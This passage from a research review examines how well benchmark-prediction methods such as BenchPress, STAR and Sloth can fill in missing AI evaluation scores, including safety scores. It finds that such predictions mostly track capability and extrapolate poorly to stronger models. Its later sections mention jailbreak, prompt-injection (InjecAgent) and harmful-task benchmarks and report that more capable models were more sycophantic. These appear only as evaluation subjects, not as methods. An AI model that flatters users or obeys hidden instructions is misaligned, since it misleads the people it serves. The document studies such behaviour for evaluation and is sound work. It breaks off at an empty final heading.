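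Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a table has 100 benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 80% of the variance in each, and the remaining 20% is independent noise. The first component explains 80.2% of the total variance and each of the other 99 explains 0.2%. Reaching 90% takes 50 components, although only the single factor is useful for prediction. The 90% rule counts noise as structure, so it gives a higher number of components when benchmarks are noisier.

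Held-out error has the opposite weakness because, as in reduced-rank regression, it tends to leave out a real factor that is supported by too few scores or affects only a few columns. Their result therefore means that their data can support at most two factors for typical benchmarks. A larger table could support more, and they list a possible third factor as an open question.

The tests and models in the table also matter. MMLU's 57 columns are subjects within one knowledge test and share a format, so they have a lot in common, whereas MERGED pools nine leaderboards that include coding tasks and chat tests marked by a language model. When a table contains both very weak and very strong models, the differences in general ability are large and the first factor dominates. Among models of similar strength, differences in specialisation account for more of the variance.

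In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, the first factor is close to a plain average of the benchmarks, and all 133 have loadings of the same sign on it. BenchPress had filled in most of the matrix, which could have produced some of this agreement, so they also checked the published scores alone. There, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first factor. The predictions rely mostly on this general factor, which helps much less in predicting benchmarks that correlate weakly with it.

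### What a median error hides

The median error doesn't show how large the errors above it are. If 51 of 100 predictions miss by 4 points and the other 49 miss by 40, the median error is 4. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose medians because they wanted to describe typical accuracy, and a few large misses would dominate an average. For safety, though, the large misses may be the most important part of the result.

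Prediction intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction, and 95% intervals were about 35 points wide. If the errors were normally distributed with a median absolute error of 4.63 points, widths of about 23 and 27 points would be enough, so large misses are more common than one would expect from the median alone. If the predicted score on a dangerous-capability evaluation were 50%, the true score could easily be 40% or 60%, and one time in ten it would fall outside the range from roughly 36% to 64%.

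Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that errors varied widely across models, with the typical error for one model up to about 40 times that for another. Ten of the 84 models had a median percentage error of 15% or more. Scores were harder to predict for low-scoring models and for models with no close match elsewhere in the table. Predictions for an unusual model, such as one trained for a narrow purpose, are therefore likely to have a larger error than the headline figure.

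In the MatrixFormer tests, a single score caused a large prediction error. On MERGED, one of the benchmarks selected as an input had scores from only two of the older models. Those scores were so similar that their standard deviation was tiny, which put a held-out model's score 15 standard deviations above their average. The correlation-based predictor relied heavily on this input even after the software capped it at 10, and its root-mean-square error for that group of held-out models rose to 1.41, compared with 0.72 for MatrixFormer. Without the group, MatrixFormer's overall lead on MERGED shrinks from 0.109 to 0.035 standard deviations. The median error across all the scores would barely have changed.

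### Columns that share only five models

Unrelated benchmarks can also look closely related when few models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best single predictor of each benchmark, requiring only that at least five models had scores on both benchmarks. The median correlation with the best predictor was 0.97, and for 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could test, the correlation was at least 0.85 in absolute value. They conclude that most benchmark scores can be inferred from one other well-chosen benchmark.

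Zeng and Papailiopoulos give an example of how such correlations can mislead. GDPval, which tests models on tasks from paid work, had a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, which tests agents that search the web. Only five models, all of them frontier models, had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that the strongest model overall tends to come top on both tests, so the correlation reflects which models happened to be in the sample. It does not show that skill at office work predicts skill at web search.

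High correlations can also arise by chance. If two benchmarks are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, the correlation across five shared models will be at least 0.85 in size about 7% of the time. Someone who searches through 30 unrelated benchmarks, each sharing five models with the target, has roughly an 88% chance of finding at least one such correlation if the comparisons are independent. A correlation of 0.99 arises by chance in only about one unrelated pair in 800, but 133 benchmarks make 8,778 pairs. The strongest accidental correlation in a table therefore tends to rise with the number of benchmarks.

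Hiding scores at random may not reveal the mistake. If only frontier models have scores on a benchmark, every hidden score also belongs to a frontier model. A predictor can then do well just by learning that frontier models score highly, yet be badly wrong about a small model or one with an unusual mix of abilities. It is more informative to count the shared models, see how varied they are, and test whether the relationship holds when each one is left out in turn.

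### What these tests measured

Almost all the benchmarks behind these results measure capability. The largest groups in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix are agent tasks, maths and coding. The matrix also includes CyberGym, the test on software vulnerabilities, which counts as a dangerous-capability evaluation but measures a skill closely related to coding. A few columns record how often models make up facts, and only one is labelled "safety". The median error of 4.63 points over all the columns therefore reflects capability almost entirely, and it would hardly change even if BenchPress predicted a behavioural safety evaluation no better than the column's average does.

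Every error figure also comes from a score that somebody chose to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check BenchPress against 2,604 published scores, but not against the 8,568 empty cells it is meant to predict. Hiding published scores at random doesn't reproduce the real gaps, which arose because developers and testers decided what to run and what to publish.

Published scores come disproportionately from popular models and benchmarks, which are the easiest to predict because they have the most data. A benchmark with 64 scores counts eight times as much in the overall error as one with eight. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also dropped models and benchmarks with too few scores before testing, which left 133 of 304 benchmarks. Their error was 4.92 points without this filter, and 3.83 when they required at least 16 models per benchmark instead of eight. Rare evaluations therefore get little or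 no weight in the headline figure.

To measure the error on empty cells directly, researchers would have to pick some at random, predict their scores, and then run the evaluations. This would cost far more than hiding published scores and would require access to the models. But researchers would learn more about predicting safety results from even a few dozen such cells in the safety columns than from thousands of hidden maths and coding scores.

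## What a model's features add, and how predictions fare for newer models

The tests described so far mostly hid scores at random, so the predictor could use other scores from the same model and often the scores of later models. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst has only its features and perhaps a few seed scores, and the model may be stronger than any other in the score matrix.

### From compute to scores

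Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Scaling laws relate compute to performance, and researchers usually fit them to one model family, a series that a developer trains in the same way at several sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extended the idea to many families at once. They assume that compute determines a few factors, which in turn determine the scores:

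$$u_i \approx \nu_f + \theta_f \log(\text{compute}_i), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(y_{ij}) \approx \alpha_j + u_i v_j^\top$$

Here $f$ is the family of model $i$, $\nu_f$ contains the family's starting level on each factor, and $\theta_f$ contains how much each factor rises when log compute rises by one. The loadings $v_j$ are the same for every family. Substituting the left equation into the right one gives a reduced-rank regression of the logit scores, with family and compute as the features.

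Ruan and colleagues checked the two halves separately. They extracted factors from the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation, and the largest alone explained nearly 80%. Within each family, the largest factor rose almost linearly with log compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. But most families have only three to five models, and a line often fits so few points well, so the high $R^2$ is limited evidence of a linear relationship.

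They then fitted the relationship between the factors and scores on harder tasks, using 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included arithmetic and word puzzles that earlier researchers had called emergent because performance seemed to jump at a certain size. Predictions from the three factors were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues think this is because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, and the predictions were still accurate.

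The successful predictions, however, used factors measured from each model's own benchmark scores, so they were predictions from seed scores. Compute, the only real feature in the comparison, predicted poorly. An analyst could improve on compute alone by fitting a separate line to each model family, but nobody knows the line's parameters, $\nu_f$ and $\theta_f$, for a new family.

### Estimating a family from its smallest model

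Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce what an analyst has to know about a new family. Their regression gives each family its own starting level on every factor but uses the same slopes for all families:

$$u_{ik} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log s_i + \beta_{k2}\log t_i + \beta_{k3}\log s_i \log t_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's size in parameters, and $t_i$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The last term lets the benefit of more data depend on the model's size. With three factors, a new family has three unknown numbers, and one small model's scores are enough to estimate them. Fitting a separate compute line for each of 12 benchmarks would require estimating 24 numbers from at least two models.

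Maia Polo and colleagues collected results for 30 model families on 12 benchmarks. For each test family in turn, they fitted their method to the other families and that family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its larger models. The errors were similar to or lower than those of a version with no shared factors. For some benchmarks, a version with the same starting level for every family did about as well, so size and data were enough. But they acknowledge that their method usually needs results from at least one model in the family.

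They named the three factors reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge on both size and data. Instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised instruction following in every family they plotted, and by far more than differences in size and data did.

This matters for behavioural safety evaluations, which also measure behaviour that developers change late in training. If refusal of harmful requests behaves like instruction following, size and data will be poor predictors of it. The family's starting level would include the effect of safety training only if the developer trained the larger models the same way as the small one. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the tuned and untuned versions of a model as separate families for this reason. The evidence for a separate instruction-following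 factor is thin, though. It relies heavily on one benchmark, IFEval, and the pattern was clear only when the regression had exactly three factors.

### Combining features with known scores

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how much features improve predictions based on scores. They collected scores for 56% of the pairings between 72 models and 29 tasks, and recorded 12 facts about each model and four about each task. The model features included family, size, amount of training data, context window (how much text the model can take in at once) and batch size (how much data it processes per training step). A neural network predicted hidden scores from different sets of information. The errors below are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

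| Information | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Features only | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Both | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Adding features to scores reduced the mean prediction error by 12%. Predictions from features alone had a slightly smaller mean error than predictions from scores alone but a larger root-mean-square error, so they included more large misses.

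The features-only result probably overstates how well features predict a new model's scores. Zhang and colleagues hid individual scores instead of whole models, so the network had usually been trained on other scores from the same model. Twelve facts are enough to identify most models, and a flexible network could use them to look up a model's typical score. In a separate test on larger models, including Llama 2 70B, the network had a higher squared error than an ordinary scaling law when it was given none of the target model's scores, but a lower one when it was given the model's scores on two tasks.

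Inconsistent scores also limit how accurate any such prediction can be. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores reported for the same model on the same task often differed between sources, typically by up to 10 points. They also entered a zero wherever a developer had not disclosed a feature, so the network could not distinguish an undisclosed value from a very small one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use written descriptions as features, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to record. Their software collects text about each model and benchmark from papers, model cards and web pages, and removes any benchmark scores. An encoder turns each description of a model into a row of 1,024 numbers, $g_i$, which a fitted matrix $X$ converts into ten factor values:

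$$u_i' = u_i + g_i X$$

The term $u_i$ comes from the model's own scores and stays near zero when the model has few scores. The description therefore largely determines the first predictions, and later scores correct them. The language model GPT-5.1 then adjusts each prediction after reading the descriptions and the scores of related models.

In one example, the factors predicted a score of 95.65 for the model InternVL3-78B on a test of image understanding. A model from the previous generation of the same family had scored 88.4, and other models of similar size between 86.8 and 88.2. GPT-5.1 lowered the prediction to 88.65, within 0.15 points of the true score. This example is a hand-picked success, so the average results are more informative.

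Wang and colleagues' main test used 28 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. They trained STAR on 194 models released before January 2025 and tested it on 91 newer ones, and they gave it an average of only 1.4 scores per new model. The error in the table is the average of the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error, in points.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 9.00 |
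| With descriptions of models | 8.50 |
| With descriptions of models and benchmarks | 8.21 |
| With GPT-5.1's adjustments as well | 7.22 |

Wang and colleagues report that STAR reduces the error by 31% compared with an earlier method, whose error was 10.50. The reduction is only 20% compared with their own predictor without features. Descriptions of the models account for only 6%, although features should help a lot here because the predictor had just one or two scores for each new model.

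### What a developer's name reveals

A model's developer is publicly known, and knowing it could help predict scores if each company's models have typical strengths and weaknesses. Greg Burnham found signs of this in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The largest factor in Epoch AI's data, general capability, explained about half the variation in scores. The next factor loaded positively on agent tasks and negatively on vision and advanced maths. The five models highest on this factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

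If this factor is real, knowing only that a new model comes from Anthropic should raise its predicted agent scores and lower its predicted maths scores, relative to its general capability. Burnham calls the factor borderline significant because it was barely larger than factors found in random data. He had also filled in missing scores from the most similar models before looking for factors. If those were often models from the same developer, this step could have strengthened the pattern.

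The domain factor in the BenchPress matrix is similar. Four of the five models with the highest values on it are Claude models, and competition maths benchmarks are among those with the most negative loadings. However, these Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, while some of the maths contests are from 2026, so the factor may partly reflect age.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether BenchPress relies on a developer's other models by removing those models before each prediction. Neither result was significant at their threshold of 0.01, with a p-value of 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points. They conclude that BenchPress relies on similar patterns of scores, whoever made the models. But a p-value of 0.011 is hardly evidence that the developer doesn't matter, and the test doesn't show whether adding the developer as a feature would help.

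Real names give a language model much more information. In the test described earlier, they cut GPT-5.5's median error from 4.70 to 3.50 points, but the hidden scores were all public, so the model may have memorized some of them.

Testing on models released after the language model's training data ends removes most of this problem. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, and collected descriptions only from the eight days after each model's release. One method they tested came from *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), in which a language model predicts a score from a written description of the test and its setup. Its mean absolute error was 16.6 points, compared with 9.7 for averaging the new model's mean score and the benchmark's mean score.

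The comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't exact, because GPT-5.5 also saw the scores of five similar models. But it suggests that a language model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for scores when the model can't recall the result. STAR's error was higher without retrieved documents (8.64) than with documents but without GPT-5.1's adjustments (8.21).

### Predicting later releases from earlier ones

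Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 models using only data from models released before each one. They revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last two figures are too low because they count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 21 known scores, the fewest this test allowed, and ten are revealed. Its 21 errors then include ten zeros, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. If a model has 31 scores, the average for the whole matrix, and its errors are roughly normal, the reported figures correspond to median errors of about 10, 6 and 5 points on the scores that BenchPress had to predict. By this estimate, most of the improvement comes from the first five revealed scores, and revealing ten gives an accuracy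 similar to that in the random-hiding test.

Including recent models in the table also improves predictions for new ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the 84 models by release date and used BenchPress to predict the scores of the newest third from three seed scores per model. Predictions were better when they trained BenchPress on the middle third than on the oldest third. A table that nobody has updated for a year will therefore give worse predictions for new models, even with just as many scores.

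Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no association between a model's size and how accurately BenchPress predicted its scores. Only 25 models had disclosed sizes, so the correlation would have had to be about 0.5 or more to pass their threshold. The test also doesn't show whether knowing a model's size would improve the predictions, because BenchPress doesn't use size or any other feature. They suggest adding features such as architecture and training data for models whose scores don't resemble any other model's.

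### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) contains the most thorough test of predictions for stronger models. It compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. This task, query-efficient evaluation, differs slightly from score completion because it gives the methods direct evidence about the target score. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, each with detailed results for at least 84 models.

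The simplest method is to ask the new model 50 random questions and use the share it answers correctly as the estimate of its full score. A slightly better method fits a ridge regression that predicts older models' full scores from their answers to the same 50 questions, then applies it to the new model. The researchers first chose at random which models to treat as new, so the new models were about as strong as the old ones. They then treated the weakest half of the models as old and the strongest 30% as new. The table gives the average absolute error in points for some of the methods.

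| Method | New models chosen at random | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Regression with a correction from the sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the old ones, the plain regression did better than most of the more elaborate methods. Choosing the questions cleverly made little difference. When the new models were stronger, the regression's error was almost five times as large, and about three times that of the simple average. Asking more questions barely helped the regression, whose error was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the simple average's error had fallen to 2.0.

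A regression fitted to weak models has no examples of high scores, and the ridge penalty pulls its predictions towards those models' average score. It therefore probably underestimates stronger models' scores in most cases, although the published average errors don't show whether predictions were too high or too low. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, underestimating a score is more harmful than overestimating it.

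The corrected method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only one that still beat the simple average overall when the new models were stronger. It uses a regression on older models' answers to predict whether the new model will answer each question correctly. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the new model gets 70% of a random 50 right. The regression predicts an average of 70% on those 50 and 65% on the other 950. The sample seems to be five points easier than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate to $70 - 0.95 \times 5 = 65.25\%$. If the regression is too pessimistic by the same amount on every question, the error cancels.

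That correction requires some of the model's answers from the evaluation being predicted. If nobody has run the evaluation on the model, those answers don't exist, and the prediction depends entirely on the old relationships still holding. Running even a small random part of the evaluation would provide a check on the prediction that other benchmarks can't, no matter how much data they supply.

Ruan and colleagues' successful predictions for stronger models seem to conflict with these results. Their predictor had far fewer weights to estimate, one for each of three factors, and it used an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%. It also used the larger models' scores on other benchmarks, which indicated how much stronger those models were. These differences probably made extrapolation more reliable, but Ruan and colleagues tested it on only a few tasks. On agent benchmarks, the models they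 held out were essentially GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Features can also help when a model is unusually strong. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, the new models had no seed scores. Adding descriptions reduced the error from 13.2 to 9.8 points for a group with next-generation capabilities, but increased it from 9.8 to 10.6 for a group with new architectures. The second group included mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each input. Wang and colleagues think the relationships between descriptions and scores drawn from conventional models were misleading for the new designs.

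### When an evaluation has no scores from any model

A new safety evaluation may have no published results. Its column is then empty, leaving no data to estimate its average or loadings. Wang and colleagues simulated this by hiding every score on the benchmarks in one category. The errors are again in points.

| Hidden category | Scores only | With descriptions | With GPT-5.1's adjustments as well |
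|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 42.1 | 46.6 | 13.0 |
| Reading text in images | 47.6 | 41.7 | 22.3 |
| Chinese | 42.2 | 39.4 | 14.5 |

The factor methods failed completely, with or without descriptions. GPT-5.1's adjustments made the predictions far more accurate, perhaps because it could judge each test's difficulty from its description. But these were established benchmarks, and many of the older models' results were public before GPT-5.1's training data ended, so it may have memorized some of them. A new safety evaluation would have no published results to memorize. Even with an error of 13 points, predictions would be too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed most danger thresholds.

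Neither STAR's 28 benchmarks nor Sloth's 12 include a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, so these results don't show whether features can predict that. The features that helped most often describe scale, data and family, which are more closely related to ability than to refusal. An analyst predicting refusals would want to know what safety training the model had, whether anyone had modified it since, and what filters are used with it. STAR could use such facts if the developer published them, but a fixed list of features such as size, batch size and context window would leave them out.

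## Whether safety evaluations share factors with other benchmarks

A predictor can fill in a missing safety score only to the extent that safety scores vary together with something already in the table. The correlation between two columns measures this. When both columns are standardised, the best straight-line prediction multiplies the known score by the correlation, $r$:

$$\hat z_{\text{missing}} = r\, z_{\text{known}}, \qquad \text{variance of the error} = 1 - r^2$$

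The known score therefore explains a fraction $r^2$ of the variance. The table compares the typical prediction error with the error from guessing the column's average.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Error, relative to guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 71% |
| 0.87 | 76% | 49% |
| 0.97 | 94% | 24% |

Halving the prediction error takes a correlation of about 0.87, so a correlation that seems high may still be of little use. A strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one.

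Adding more benchmarks helps only if they bring new information. If $k$ known benchmarks each have a correlation of $r$ with the missing one and $c$ with each other, together they explain

$$\frac{k r^2}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

If a capability benchmark has a correlation of $r = 0.6$ with a safety evaluation, it explains 36% of the variance in the safety scores. Capability benchmarks are strongly correlated with each other. If that correlation is $c = 0.8$, a second benchmark raises the share to 40%, and adding more like it could never raise the share above 45%. A second benchmark that predicted the safety scores equally well but was uncorrelated with the first would raise it to 72%. These figures assume that the analyst knows the correlations exactly, and estimating them from a few models makes the predictions worse.

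### The safety column in the BenchPress matrix

The one column labelled "safety" in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix is a score from OLMES, a suite of standard tests from the Allen Institute for AI. When they searched for the best single predictor of each benchmark, the safety score had the weakest match. Its best predictor was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a correlation of 0.622. HumanEval therefore explains about 39% of the variance in the safety score, while the best predictor for the median benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 and explains 94%.

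The safety column is harder to predict than the error in points suggests. The prediction from HumanEval had a median error of 5.81 points, not much more than BenchPress's overall 4.63. But a correlation of 0.622 reduces the error by only about a fifth, so guessing the average would have given a median error of roughly 7.4 points. The predictions come fairly close mainly because the models' safety scores are fairly close together.

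Even the 39% figure is very uncertain, because the column may have as few as eight scores. If eight models have both scores, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.15 to 0.92. With 20 models, it would still be about 0.25 to 0.83. Picking the best of many columns has probably inflated both this correlation and the median of 0.97. Selective publication of safety results could also distort the correlation.

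The safety column also seems to have less in common with the rest because its loading on the general capability factor is among the five smallest of 133. CyberGym, the test on software vulnerabilities, seems to fit in much better. It is not among the five columns whose best predictors are weakest, so its best predictor has a correlation of at least 0.85 and explains at least 72% of its variance, unless CyberGym was the one column with too few shared models to test. One column of each kind is too little to generalise from, but other researchers have compared many more safety benchmarks.

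### Which safety benchmarks track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, which is easy to do if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. They gave 26 chat models capability scores based on the largest factor in the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. This factor explained about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw scores, between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher meant safer.

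| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Variance in ranks explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally wrong | +0.82 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | 66% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | +0.33 | 11% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | +0.20 | 4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past refusals | −0.31 | 10% |
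| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 | 25% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 45% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | 77% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was 0.68 on average. Jailbreak resistance and most of the bias tests were only weakly related to capability. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons.

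Ren and colleagues regard a high correlation with capability as a defect in a safety benchmark, since a developer can then raise the score just by training a larger model. Although the same correlation makes a missing score easier to impute, an evaluator learns little from a predicted ETHICS score except that the model is capable, which the benchmarks used to predict it already showed. Jailbreak resistance would be much more useful to predict, but capability explained only about a tenth of its variance.

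The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which could do very little, to Mixtral 8x22B, and a range this wide makes any link with capability look stronger. If the spread in capability were half as large and the relationship otherwise the same, the correlation for ETHICS would fall from 0.82 to about 0.58, and the share of variance explained from 68% to 34%. The correlation among frontier models alone is probably closer to the lower figure. All the models in the sample are also more than two years old.

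### Whether safety benchmarks predict each other

A model's score on one safety benchmark might help predict its score on another, even if its capability doesn't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. Because they ran every test themselves, their data avoids the missing scores and mixture of testers that complicate public data. They grouped the benchmarks by what they are meant to measure, using labels such as "reasoning", "refusal" and "bias". They then dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and checked whether the remaining 48 ranked the models in similar orders.

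Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label were mostly correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often were not. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A model's good score on one bias benchmark may therefore not help predict its score on another. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern when they separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

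They found the same difference in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers once with a single trait per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy by the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted value than a wrong one. Separate traits raised this probability slightly, by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label.

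Safety benchmarks on ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to each other. BBQ, a bias benchmark, contains questions about ambiguous social situations, where the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. A model can get these wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In Desai and colleagues' data, BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Capability scores could therefore help estimate a missing BBQ accuracy score, but the estimate would be weak evidence about bias.

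Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the correlation was strong. That would make over-refusal a useful predictor of refusal, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reported a near-zero correlation using different models and tests. An analyst should therefore check whether the relationship holds for the particular tests involved.

### An apparent trade-off that disappeared

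Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark could replace another when a developer ranks models. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
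- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models had usable results on it.

Eighteen models had results on the first three. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance in ranks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Wang, Han and colleagues also looked for factors larger than those in random data of the same size and found none. They point out that 18 models are too few to establish a factor structure, so this result does not rule out shared factors.

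Early results from seven models suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. An analyst with only the first seven models would have concluded that this R-Judge score explained 41% of the variance in AgentHarm ranks. For a model one standard deviation above average on R-Judge, they would have predicted an AgentHarm result 0.64 standard deviations below average, whereas the larger sample gives no reason to predict anything other than an average result.

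The analyst could have seen how uncertain the correlation of −0.64 was by calculating a confidence interval. With seven models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. In the same study, the correlation between MMLU, the knowledge test, and recognising harmless records also shrank, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

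The results from eighteen models don't settle the matter either, because a moderate relationship is still possible. The interval around the estimate of +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, and when a single developer's models were left out, the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on the developer.

In the same study, one safety score did seem to help predict another. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of jailbreak resistance, after adjusting for scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This accounts for 52% of the remaining variance in ranks. Capability had a correlation of only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance in the original group of models, and 0.34 in a larger group of 41. One AgentHarm score would therefore help an analyst predict jailbreak resistance more than many knowledge tests would.

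This result is less surprising given that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The estimate is also imprecise. When Wang, Han and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, or from 3% to 94% of the variance. Still, the result supports choosing seed scores from tests of nearly the same behaviour as the missing evaluation.

### What low agreement could mean

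Safety benchmarks can be well made and still have low correlations. Desai and colleagues suggest that many safety concepts have several dimensions, which need not rise and fall together. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that can vary separately. A model could be good at refusing requests for help with weapons but bad at refusing requests for help with fraud, so tests that weight the two differently would rank models differently.

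If this is the explanation, safety scores are predictable in principle, but describing the table takes more factors, and each new model needs a seed score for every factor. Wang, Han and colleagues similarly did not expect their benchmarks to agree, because recognising unsafe behaviour, resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different skills. A seed score from one safety benchmark would then be no more useful for predicting the other skills than a maths score.

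Noise is another possible explanation. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of two tests, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

Noise probably can't account for most of the disagreement, though. If both tests had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.22 would imply a true correlation of 0.31, which explains only about 10% of the variance. For the true correlation to be 0.8, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.28, too low for either test to be much use for ranking models. Wang, Han and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

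Scoring choices can also change how predictable a safety score is, even when the models' answers stay the same. Ren and colleagues scored the confidence of the same models on MMLU in two ways. One was calibration error, which had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. The other was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes, which had a correlation of 0.96. In the simplest case, where $c$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $a(c)$ is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the Brier score is

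$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The refinement term of the Brier score is small for a model that is nearly always right, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. Capability scores can therefore predict the Brier score well while being almost useless for predicting calibration.

R-Judge has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU across 20 models, but accuracy on the harmless records alone correlated at only 0.16. The official score, F1, is even harder to interpret because a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested.

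How similarly two benchmarks rank models can depend more on their format than on their subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by a language model. In predicting how similar two benchmarks were, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, against 0.138 for sharing a subject. For example, the ranking from a multiple-choice refusal test was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests marked by a language model.

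An analyst can use this by choosing seed scores from evaluations in the same format as the missing one. But the prediction may then partly reflect how a language model grades a certain style of answer, instead of how safe the answers are.

Language-model judges can also make obvious errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything, including the unsafe requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, marked many of these letters as unsafe. Such scores would appear to show that the models had become less safe, when they had lost the ability to write a coherent reply.

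### Capability, training choices and two recent models

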